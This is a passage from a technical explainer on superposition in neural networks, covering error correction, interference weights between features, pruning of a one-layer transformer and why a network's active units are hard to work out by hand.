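An error of 0.1 is harmless in a final reading with a threshold of 0.5, but in a deep network it carries into the next layer's computation. Suppose each layer copies a feature that is either 0 or 1 using ReLU(2f − 1). If the feature is absent, this removes any error of up to 0.5. If the feature is present, the error doubles at each layer, so a value of 0.95 becomes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0.

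Two ReLUs can protect both. Hänni and colleagues use the function

3 ReLU(f − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(f − 2/3)

which is 0 for any input up to 1/3 and 1 for any input from 2/3 upwards. A value of 0.95 becomes 1, and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. When the input is above 2/3, both neurons are active, but their difference no longer changes. A network can therefore suppress noise with active neurons as well as silent ones. Between the two limits the function is steep, so an error of 0.6 on an absent feature becomes 0.8 and, after another such step, 1.

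Giving every feature its own pair of neurons would defeat the purpose of superposition, so the correction layer in the proof rounds shared values. The layer first reads each feature along its direction, then adds the feature's value, with random signs, to a small random set of about √(m/k) places, or 50 places when m is 10,000 and k is 4. It rounds the sum at each place to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which completely removes any interference below 1/3. The rounded values form a new hidden vector in which each feature has a new direction.

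Rounding can fail when the interference at a place is too large, or when three or more active features write to the same place and their sum exceeds 2. Hänni and colleagues show that such collisions have little effect when k is small enough, because each feature also writes to many other places. The new directions still overlap, so some interference remains. They show that a correction layer reduces the interference by a fixed factor if the initial interference is small enough and d is at most about m^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors.

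With a correction layer after each computing layer, the number of layers can be as large as any fixed power of d. The required width is about d^(2/3) k², again ignoring logarithmic factors, and the network gives the right result on all but a negligible share of inputs. The method depends on features being 0 or 1. If a feature could validly be 0.6, the correction layer would treat part of that value as an error.

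### Circuits that share neurons

Hand-built networks have also combined many small circuits, each doing its own calculation over several layers. Suppose a network with m neurons per layer contains T circuits, each c neurons wide, and only k circuits are in use on any input. Each circuit neuron is spread over several of the large network's neurons, and two circuits may share a few of these.

An active circuit leaks some of its signal into the idle circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the weights of those idle circuits turn the leaked signal into new noise, some of which lands on neurons that active circuits use. An idle circuit has no signal of its own, but its weights are still there. The noise therefore depends on the total number of circuits as well as on the number in use. From the second layer onwards, its typical size in an active circuit is roughly

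(c/m) √(kT)

and it grows with the square root of the number of further layers. A network with only one computing layer does not have this problem, so experiments on such networks can miss it.

The activation threshold is the main protection against interference. If the interference is small, neurons that serve only idle circuits stay off and pass nothing on. But once it is large enough to switch some of them on, they carry more interference into the next layer, which switches on still more neurons. The formula assumes this does not happen.

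In one test, the hand-coded network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits, each four neurons wide. Without sharing neurons, the circuits would have needed 2,228 per layer. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional arrow of length 1 by a fixed angle at every layer if an on–off signal marked the circuit as active. Two ReLUs refreshed this signal at each layer, removing errors of up to 0.25. The network did not correct the arrow in this way, because the arrow could validly point in any direction.

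The researchers measured the distance between the arrow's correct position and the position that they read from the network. A distance of 1 is no better than always guessing the average position, which is the centre of the circle. The average circuit did better than this for the first three of five rotations, and for the first four when only one circuit was active. The worst cases were much poorer:

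| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which every circuit beat the guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The measured errors matched the theory while they were small, then grew faster than predicted as idle neurons began to fire.

The theory worked when T(c/m)² was below about 0.004. For circuits four neurons wide in a layer of 1,000, that allows at most 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit applied to a layer of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. So sharing helps only in networks wider than the one tested, at least with this method of construction.

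### Storing features and computing with them

As noted in the discussion of the Welch bound, the number of directions that fit into m dimensions with small overlaps grows exponentially with m. A network cannot compute nearly that many features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this by counting the tasks that a network might have to perform.

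One example is a network that must be able to rearrange d features in any order, depending on its weights. Each of the d! possible orders requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits. If the network has a single m × m weight matrix with 8 bits per weight, m must be at least about 1,520. Storing the features, by contrast, takes a number of neurons proportional only to log d, and log₂ of a million is about 20.

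The same argument applies to lists of ANDs. In general, computing d output features takes at least about √(d log d) neurons, assuming a constant number of bits per weight, so a network with m neurons can compute at most about m² / log m features. The proof makes no assumptions about the activation function or the wiring, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make some mistakes. The limit holds even if no input has more than two active features. It comes from how much information the weights can hold, so arranging the feature directions differently cannot raise it.

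Shi and colleagues explain in their summary that the bound applies to a network design that can perform every task in a family, given suitable weights. It does not imply that any particular task is hard. This is why the layer that computes all pairwise ANDs can be so narrow when its inputs are separate. The layer performs the same task whichever ANDs the network uses later, and the weights that read from it select among them. Adler and Shavit note that an early version of that construction beats their bound because only the neurons are in superposition, while the inputs and outputs are separate.

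They also describe a network that comes close to the limit. It computes d chosen ANDs with about √d neurons, times a logarithmic factor, and both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. It makes no errors, so any number of copies can be chained without correction layers. When each input feature affects only a few outputs, the network sends it to small, overlapping groups of neurons assigned to those outputs. This assumes a small, fixed k. For larger k, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about k 2^k log d. At k = 10, k 2^k alone is 10,240, so the method is efficient only for very sparse inputs.

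### Do trained networks use these methods?

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The absolute-value network is evidence that training can find some form of computation in superposition. Adler and Shavit also report that, in later work by Adler and others, small networks trained in the ordinary way developed the overlapping groups of neurons used in Adler and Shavit's construction. Both results concern toy networks whose features the researchers defined in advance.

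The circuits that training produces may also depend on whether the network has noise to remove. In preliminary experiments with a single computing layer, circuits trained without added noise spread over many neurons. Adding noise to the inputs, to imitate interference from earlier layers, led each circuit to use only a small share of the neurons. A circuit that uses fewer neurons picks up less noise, as the hand-built circuits would suggest. However, these experiments trained the networks on squared error, which only weakly penalizes placing two circuits on exactly the same neurons.

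The evidence for language models is indirect. If a model has correction layers, a small change to its activations should have little effect on its output, because later layers would round the change away. A change large enough to pass the rounding limit should have a much greater effect. Hänni and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the activation vectors of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Within a plateau, small changes to the activations barely altered the output.

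Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. A plateau shows that the model damps small disturbances, but not that it does so feature by feature, or that the disturbances it normally damps come from overlapping directions. They also say that their framework, which assumes sparse features with values of 0 or 1, could turn out to be the wrong way to look at computation in real networks.

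## Interference in the weights between features

Suppose researchers have found every feature direction in a network exactly. They might hope to read the network as a wiring diagram, with one number for the connection from each feature to each unit in a later layer. As with the pentagon neuron that detected "1 or 2", the connection from feature j to a unit i with weights v_i is

V_ij = v_i·w_j

This number is a virtual weight. It comes from multiplying the matrices between the feature and the unit, and the network does not store it.

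When thousands of features share a few hundred dimensions, v_i and w_j are almost never exactly at right angles, so nearly every feature has a connection to nearly every unit. Many of these connections link a feature to an unrelated unit.

### How one connection becomes many

Chris Olah described this effect, which he called weight superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of research notes from the AI company's interpretability team. He considers two layers whose features are in superposition, and a table A of the ideal connections between those features. To fit the table into the smaller network, each ideal connection A_kl becomes a matrix that reads along feature l's direction in one layer and writes along feature k's direction in the next. The network's actual weight matrix is roughly the sum of these matrices. If u_i is the direction of feature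 i in the later layer, reading a virtual weight back out gives

V_ij = Σ_{k,l} A_kl (u_i·u_k)(w_l·w_j)

Every ideal connection therefore contributes to every virtual weight, in proportion to the product of two overlaps, one in each layer.

If both layers store five features as a pentagon, and the only ideal connection runs from feature 1 to feature 1 with strength 1, all 25 virtual weights between the layers are nonzero. For example, the virtual weight between the two copies of feature 2 is 0.309², or about 0.10. The weight from feature 3 to feature 4 is (−0.809)², or about 0.65, which is positive because it is the product of two negative overlaps.

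If the circuit instead copies all five features, each intended virtual weight is 2.5, with 1 from its own connection and 1.5 from the other four. Olah observed that interference between weights can be constructive in this way. The unintended virtual weights also grow, to 0.77 between neighbours and −2.02 between features two steps apart. Dividing the matrix by 2.5 restores the intended weights to 1 and leaves the table of overlaps between features.

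Trained networks may not add up their connections like this. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider a network that must double two features that share one dimension in opposite directions. Adding the two connections gives a weight of 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, but a weight of 2 is enough to double both features. They suspect that the combined weight is sometimes closer to the maximum of the separate weights than to their sum, which would make it harder to recover the ideal table from the weights.

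### Two definitions of an interference weight

Interference in virtual weights can reasonably be defined in at least two ways, which Olah and colleagues stress are different. The first defines it as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, the strength the connection would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. The second uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Researchers set one virtual weight to zero, leave the rest alone and measure how the loss changes. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

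Suppose a connection's ideal weight is 1 and its virtual weight in the network is 0.8. The connection contains −0.2 of interference when compared with the ideal, but the whole 0.8 is real under the loss test because the network does worse without it. The definitions can also conflict when the ideal weight is zero. If the virtual weight offsets some other interference, removing it raises the loss, so it is real under the loss test.

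Both tests take a lot of computation. A dictionary of ten million features has 10¹⁴ virtual weights, too many to test separately. The loss test also treats weights one at a time. If one virtual weight adds 0.5 to a unit's pre-activation and another subtracts 0.5 on the same inputs, removing either one alone may raise the loss, even though removing both changes nothing.

### Toy models with known connections

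Olah and colleagues looked for interference weights in a toy network whose intended circuit they knew. They reused the network that Elhage and colleagues had trained to store and recover sparse features, but treated it as a circuit that should connect each feature only to its own output. The network stores 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. The circuit therefore has 10,000 virtual weights, of which only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are intended.

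They trained the network twice with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the training examples, and compared the same virtual weight in the two networks. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were independent, so the size of one in the first network did not predict its size in the second. They had deliberately stopped training before it finished, because this better matched an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds. The interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

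In this toy model, a reader could ignore small weights. That would not work for a feature in the language model that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, because its real and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a more complicated circuit with 128 input features and 128 outputs. They divided the features into eight groups of 16 and allowed connections only within a group. About one in ten of the allowed connections existed, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions.

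About 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights in this network correspond to real connections. The two matrices on either side of the bottleneck contain only 4,096 numbers in total, so training cannot set every virtual weight independently. In the simpler network, every real connection has an ideal strength of 1, but here many are weak. Random directions in 16 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.25, which exceeds the ideal strength of a quarter of the real connections, so no size cutoff can keep the weak real connections and remove the strong interference.

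Interference weights can grow especially large where they cause little error. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues made two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A connection between two features that never occur together cannot cause an error on the training inputs, so shrinking it would not reduce the training error.

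The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims. They had trouble finding a toy model with the right behaviour, and the more complicated network no longer resembled the language model once fully trained. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) could reproduce the results reliably only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features and training the other.

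### Weighting connections by joint activity

If the most misleading weights join features that never meet, a natural remedy is to check which features are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) recount in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity. If s_i is the output of unit i, the two versions are

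ERA = V_ij × average of (f_j when unit i is active, and 0 otherwise)

TWERA = V_ij × average of (f_j s_i) / average of s_i

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average amount that feature j contributes to unit i, counting the contribution as zero on inputs where unit i is inactive. Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which unit i is strongly active.

The table shows three invented connections to a unit that is active on 5% of inputs. All values are 1 when active.

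| Connection | Virtual weight | Inputs with both active | ERA | TWERA | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, but the two are never active together | 0.9 | 0% | 0 | 0 | None |
| Weak, but the two are often active together | 0.1 | 4% | 0.004 | 0.08 | Slightly lower output |
| Strong inhibition that always keeps the unit silent | −2 | 0% | 0 | 0 | The unit fires on more inputs |

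Both scores correctly discard the connection in the top row, but they also discard the one in the bottom row, which determines whether the unit fires. Joint activity cannot distinguish a weight that never matters from one that prevents the unit from firing whenever its input is active.

False firings cause the opposite mistake. When features 2 and 5 of the pentagon falsely switch on unit 1, the connection from feature 2 to unit 1 gets a positive ERA score because its source and target are both active, even though the connection helped cause the error.

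TWERA scores also depend on the inputs used to calculate them. A network's scores may differ between legal documents and computer code, even though its virtual weights are the same for both. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects to this dependence and considers the scores unreliable for analysing a network from its weights alone, because they can differ greatly from the original weights.

Olah and colleagues tested four scores (ERA, TWERA, raw size and the frequency of joint activity) in their more complicated toy model, using the loss test as the standard. The scores looked more promising when judged by the share of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by the number of real weights they found, which means they tended to miss the less important connections.

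In the later replication, Arora and colleagues learned the scores directly. At each training step, their method picked a random number k, kept roughly the k virtual weights with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss of the resulting network. The learned scores far outperformed all four earlier scores. Removing some of the virtual weights even reduced the network's loss, which is good evidence that those weights were harmful as a group. The method had an advantage here that it would not have in a real network, because the toy circuit was sparse by design and had only a couple of hundred connections to find.

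### Interference in a trained language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their network has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. It represents each token as a 256-dimensional vector, called the residual stream. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, and then a block of 1,024 neurons, called the MLP, adds its output. A final matrix converts the result into a score, or logit, for each of the 4,096 tokens that could come next, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

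Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using 4,096 sparsely active features. Each feature has its own threshold. A correction term supplies whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The researchers left out the normalization that transformers usually apply to the residual stream, which makes each path through the network a fixed product of matrices.

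Multiplying out those matrices gives about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of original parameters:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions directly to logits | 21 |
| Tokens and positions directly to features | 21 |
| Features to logits | 17 |
| Tokens and positions through attention to logits | 84 |
| Tokens and positions through attention to features | 84 |
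| Pairs of tokens or positions, which determine where attention goes | 105 |

One weight connects the token "IN" directly to the logit for "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight raises the score of a token that is always wrong there.

The researchers found this while studying how the model completes the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the right next token is "E". The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". None of the three paths ranks "E" first, but all of them score it fairly highly, so it has the highest total when the model adds them up.

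This is stronger evidence than a strange connection between two learned features, because a learned feature might poorly describe what the network represents. Here the misleading weight connects two tokens, whose identities are not in doubt.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. They count a weight as interference if it is ineffective or harmful, so their definition follows the loss test rather than the comparison with an ideal weight.

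The amount of change is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a virtual weight V from a source with value f to the logit of a token that the model gives probability P, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ V² × average of f² P(1 − P)

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. When f = 1, a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 is about 2,300 times as effective as a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001. The large "utions" weight hardly changes the probabilities because other paths push that logit far down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

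Helpfulness for a weight to a logit is the average of

log(1 − P(1 − e^(−Vf))) + Vf if the token really does come next

When the token does not come next, only the logarithm remains, and it is negative when V is positive. A positive weight to a token that never follows its source therefore raises the loss on every input where the source is present, though the increase may be tiny. With V = 3, f = 1 and P = 0.00001, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.00001 nats. The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing all 4,096 tokens with equal probability gives 8.32. When the effect is this small, training puts very little pressure on the weight.

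Weights that end at a transcoder feature need different treatment, because the feature has a threshold. Turner and colleagues subtract the weight's contribution from the pre-activation and check what the feature would then do. This captures inhibition, which ERA misses because it multiplies the weight by the source's value and counts the result only when the feature is active. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.35, the pre-activation is 0.2, and one weight contributes −0.5. Without that weight the pre-activation would be 0.7 and the feature would be active, so the method counts the weight as keeping the feature inactive.

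The researchers calculated effectiveness for all 331 million virtual weights, using about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness is much harder to measure, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the average is close to zero. The researchers estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

The size of a weight did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful or easy to understand. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were both, since they raised the scores of fragments of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights connected to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting that feature's weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones. Only the very top of the ranking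 was free of harmful weights. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and in every group of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

### How much is left after pruning

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a circuit small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

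| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

The increases are small compared with the 4.9-nat gap between the trained model and uniform guessing, and removing weights by size did far worse. But the 50 million weights left in the last row are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has, performance dropped sharply.

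A better score for choosing the weights might not help much. In the random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness. This alone is weak evidence, since measurement noise around zero would also make about half of the averages positive. But tens of percent of the weights were still helpful when counting only those whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a one-layer model, that is tens of millions of weights.

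Most virtual weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of them would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights. The estimate adds up the helpfulness of weights tested one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

They conclude that the model is still dense when described in terms of tokens and transcoder features, meaning that it has too many meaningful connections. They think a different description might make the same network sparse, but they do not test this. For example, if tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Some of the transcoder's features are also polysemantic, so part of the density may come from this particular transcoder.

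The result is compatible with the success of learned scores in the toy model, because there Arora and colleagues were recovering a circuit known to be sparse. A good score can pick out a few hundred real connections among thousands of false ones, but it cannot reduce the number of real connections.

Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits the trained weights into components instead of using connections between features. Only a few components should matter on any input. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has yet tested whether this separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect the same problem to return, because multiplying the components together through the residual stream also gives virtual weights between them.

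### A feature that fires on new lines

Most of these results concern the model's output, where a weight makes a token more or less likely. When a virtual weight leads to a feature with a threshold, it matters whether the weight helps to activate the feature. Shi and colleagues point out that this can't be determined from the usual calculation, which multiplies a source's value by a virtual weight to get its direct contribution to a transcoder feature. That calculation assumes the feature is already active and leaves out its threshold.

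Turner and colleagues worked through one feature in detail. It fires on the token for a new line, mostly in computer code that declares a series of similar items, and much more weakly on some other whitespace tokens, such as runs of spaces. Its pre-activation has four parts:

- the direct input from the current token,
- the direct input from the current position in the text,
- the input from positions that arrives through attention,
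- the input from earlier tokens that arrives through attention.

The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions, so someone reading the weights could wrongly conclude that it fires at particular places in the text. The new-line token has only a weak positive weight, far down the list.

The error comes from counting only the direct path from positions to the feature. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and changes in the two inputs nearly cancel. When the direct input rises by 1, the attention input falls by 0.993 on average. For example, they might be 0.9 and −0.7 at one position, and 0.3 and −0.1 at another, with a total of 0.2 both times. Their sum is therefore nearly constant, and even at its largest it supplies only about 30% of the input required for the feature to fire. So position hardly affects when the feature fires, even though each position weight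 is large.

The input from earlier tokens is what varies. In code, both new lines and other whitespace attend to tokens such as "public" and ");", and both receive similar amounts of input from them. This signals that the text is the right kind of code, but it does not distinguish a new line from a space. The direct token weights do that. If P is the total position input and t is the weight from the current token, the feature fires only when

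input from earlier tokens > θ − P − t

A negative token weight t raises the input the feature needs from earlier tokens. With θ = 1, P = 0.2, and invented token weights of 0.05 for a new line and −0.8 for a space, the feature needs 0.75 to fire on the new line and 1.6 to fire on the space. If attention supplies 1.2 in both cases, the feature fires only on the new line.

The most important weights are the negative ones from whitespace tokens, whose main effect is to keep the feature off. Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness puts them near the top, along with the new-line weight. ERA would largely miss them because it counts a connection only when the feature is active.

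Even with the right weights, a reader cannot predict whether the feature will fire on a given line of code, because that depends on how much input arrives through attention, which varies with the earlier tokens. If that input were 1.7 instead of 1.2, the same space would activate the feature.

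## Why the active units cannot be worked out by inspection

The new-line feature is hard to predict because it fires when a sum passes a threshold, and part of that sum changes with the text. Every thresholded unit works this way. When interference is too large to ignore, even someone who has the weights and a list of the features present has to add up each unit's input. Some totals are so close to the threshold that the addition must be precise, and a mistake about one layer carries over into the calculated inputs to the next.

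### Pairs of features do not settle the sum

A complete table of overlaps among 100 features has 4,950 entries, one for each pair, which a person could read in an afternoon. But the same features form 75,287,520 different sets of five, and each set gives the units different totals.

Checking pairs of features can miss failures that take more than two. Suppose a unit with θ = 0.35 overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other features. If each active feature has value 1, any three of them contribute 0.3 and the unit stays off, but any four contribute 0.4 and make it fire.

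A person could calculate the exact interference in a single layer from the table in about an hour, by adding the right five entries for each of the 100 units. They could also rule out some units permanently, because if the k largest overlaps in a unit's row add up to less than θ, no set of k features with values up to 1 can make that unit fire falsely.

That check fails when many features are active. The earlier example has 10,000 features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and 50 of them are active. The 50 largest overlaps in a typical row add up to about 4.6, 13 times a threshold of 0.35. The check would clear no units, so the person would have to do the sum for the particular 50 features present.

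### Totals close to the threshold

In the pentagon of five directions, with every threshold at 0.35, raising feature 1 from 1 to 1.14 switches on units 2 and 5. A list that describes feature 1 only as "present" or "about 1" therefore doesn't determine whether those two units are active.

Rounding the overlaps between features can give the wrong answer for many units. With 50 of the 10,000 features active at value 1, the interference at a unit is typically about 0.22, and roughly 600 units fire falsely. If a person tries to identify them using overlaps rounded to two decimal places, each total is off by about 0.02, which is enough to put roughly 85 units on the wrong side of the threshold θ. A third decimal place reduces this to eight or nine. Most units are far enough from θ for a rough sum to give the right answer, but the person can't tell which ones without doing the rough sum first.

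### Mistakes in a second layer

We can add a second layer to the pentagon. One new unit, the pair detector, adds the outputs of units 2 and 5 and has a threshold of 0.9. Another, the feature-1 detector, takes the output of unit 1 and has a threshold of 0.2. Someone who relies on the labels and ignores interference would expect each first-layer unit to output its feature's value minus 0.35.

| Features present | First-layer units expected to fire | First-layer units that fire | Pair detector's input, expected / actual | Feature-1 detector's input, expected / actual |
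|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5, value 1 each | 2, 5 | 1 | 1.30 / 0 | 0 / 0.27 |
| 2 at value 1, 5 at value 0.5 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.11 |
| 1 and 2, value 1 each | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.65 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.96 |
| 1, value 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 0 / 1.15 | 2.65 / 2.65 |

When features 2 and 5 are both present at value 1, the labels imply that the pair detector will fire (0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30) and the feature-1 detector will stay silent. Instead, the pair detector receives nothing and stays silent because interference has silenced both of its sources, while the feature-1 detector fires because it receives 0.27 from a unit that fired falsely.

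Errors do not always spread. When feature 5 drops to 0.5, the labels are wrong about units 1 and 5, but both detectors stay inactive, as expected, because the errors do not push either detector's input above its threshold.

Correctly predicting which first-layer units fire does not guarantee a correct prediction for the next layer either. When features 1 and 2 are present, exactly the expected units fire, but positive interference raises unit 2's output from 0.65 to 0.96, and the pair detector for features 2 and 5 fires even though feature 5 is absent. The detector also fires when feature 1 is present alone at value 3. Features 2 and 5, at equal values, would have to exceed about 4.2 to activate it.

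Training adjusts the second layer to the first layer's actual outputs, so a trained network might not contain such a pair detector. It might detect features 2 and 5 in some other way, or not at all. This is a reason to expect fewer errors in the network's behaviour, but it makes the labels less useful to the reader, because the second layer's weights would suit the actual outputs rather than those the labels suggest.

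### Activation patterns and the polytope lens

If someone already knows which units are active, the rest of the calculation is simple. Let W be the table of the first layer's weights, V the table of the next layer's weights, and D a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit and zeros everywhere else. The input to the next layer is

V D (W h − θ)

For a fixed D, this is a linear map plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore a collection of such maps, and the activation pattern determines which one applies.

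The pair detector shows how much the maps can differ. When units 1 and 2 are active, its input is w_2·h − 0.35, so it measures how far h extends along feature 2's direction. When units 1, 2 and 5 are active, its input is

w_2·h + w_5·h − 0.7 = 0.618 w_1·h − 0.7

because w_2 + w_5 = 0.618 w_1. With the same weights, it now measures how far h extends along feature 1's direction.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues call this view of a network the polytope lens. Each neuron has a flat boundary in input space and is active on one side of it. These boundaries divide the space into regions called polytopes, each with its own activation pattern and linear map. In the pentagon, five straight lines divide the plane into 16 regions, so only 16 of the 32 patterns can occur. The active units can be: none, any one, any two neighbours, or any three in a row. Units 2 and 5 can never both be active without unit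 1, because their pre-activations add up to 0.618 times that of unit 1. If both exceed 0.35, unit 1's must exceed 1.13.

The number of patterns soon becomes too large to list. A single layer of 100 neurons that reads a 10-dimensional vector can have up to about 19 trillion patterns. In later layers, the boundaries bend where they meet those of earlier layers. Black and colleagues say the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

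This depends on the regions' maps being related. Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state of one neuron, so their maps differ only by that neuron's contribution. When Black and colleagues grouped similar activation patterns from GPT-2 small, most of the groups had recognizable meanings. They also found directions, in both GPT-2 small and an image classifier, that kept largely the same meaning across many patterns. So a person who gets a few units wrong might still be right about what the network represents. But changing only the strength of a representation can change its meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up the image classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, it classified the picture as a cheetah.

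Even with the polytope lens, one has to compare each unit's sum with its threshold to find out which units are active and therefore which region h is in.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Saying that nobody can work out the active units from the weights could mean that a person cannot do the arithmetic, that no description shorter than the weights would give the answer, or that the problem is hard even for a computer. So far the argument supports only the first of these. A layer of 10,000 units, each with 1,000 input dimensions, takes about ten million multiplications. A person taking ten seconds over each would need more than three years without a break, while an ordinary computer needs a fraction of a second.

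Some networks have feature directions regular enough to describe without listing every coordinate. For the pentagon, "five directions, 72 degrees apart" replaces all ten coordinates. Ten thousand random directions in 1,000 dimensions have no such regularity, so predicting their interference exactly requires all ten million coordinates or a description just as long. Trained networks probably fall between these cases, but nobody has measured where.

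Adler and Shavit's lower bound, which holds even for a network with most of its weights pruned, does not prove that the active units cannot be worked out by inspection. The bound applies to a whole family of tasks, so a particular network could have a much shorter description. A long description can also be easy to use. For example, a list of where each of a million reordered features goes takes millions of bits, but anyone can look up a single entry. However, this list describes only what the network is supposed to do and leaves out the interference.

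A computer can find the active units efficiently by running the forward pass, so that problem is not computationally hard, but related problems are. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find circuits, which are groups of neurons that account for some behaviour, in multilayer perceptrons. These are networks made only of layers of neurons like those described here. A problem counts as tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

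| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which neurons reach a given activation on every input in one set and on no input in another? | Polynomial time |
| Which group of neurons reproduces the output for one input, and which neuron in it is indispensable? | Polynomial time |
| Is there a group of at most u neurons that reproduces the output for one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there such a group that works for every possible input? | Complete for a class thought to be harder still |
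| Does the output for one input survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | As hard as NP-complete problems, but manageable if the group is small |

Finding the neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another is the task closest to mental simulation, and it is easy because a computer can run the network on each input. It is also easy to find a group with one indispensable neuron by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting back the last one removed. The remaining group may contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

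The harder questions are hard because the group of neurons must be small. They remain hard even for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. A computer may therefore find the activation pattern quickly but still have no efficient way to find the smallest set of neurons that explains the output.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, assuming that NP-hard problems are intractable. Trained networks could still have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the existing evidence points against this, but they say the results should not paralyze interpretability research. None of the problems in the table involves overlapping features, so the difficulty of finding small circuits does not come from interference.

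### Simulating a larger network

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger, sparser one with the same features but a separate neuron for each. A person could avoid the interference sum by reasoning about that larger network, where the labels are always right. Engineers do something similar when they reason about computer chips in zeros and ones instead of exact voltages.

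The comparison works best for networks that remove interference between layers, as the hand-built networks with correction layers do. It can also work well without correction if few features are active. Suppose each of the pentagon's five features is independently active 5% of the time and always has value 1 when active. Simulating the larger network then gives the right first-layer pattern for about 95% of the inputs with at least one active feature.

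On the remaining 5% of inputs, interference determines which units fire. For features 2 and 5, the larger network activates the pair detector, while the smaller one activates the feature-1 detector. The person has correctly predicted what an ideal network would do, but not what this network does.

There may also be no larger network simple enough for a person to simulate. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the idea of a larger network in toy models and offered it as a hypothesis about real ones. In the one-layer language model discussed earlier, tens of millions of connections between tokens and learned features still helped it. Even without interference, that network would have far too many terms for a person to add up.

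### Reading a formula from the weights

A person can sometimes learn what a network computes from its weights alone, even when its neurons are polysemantic. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to evaluate a logical formula. The formula divided 16 true-or-false variables into eight pairs and was true if both variables in at least one pair were true.

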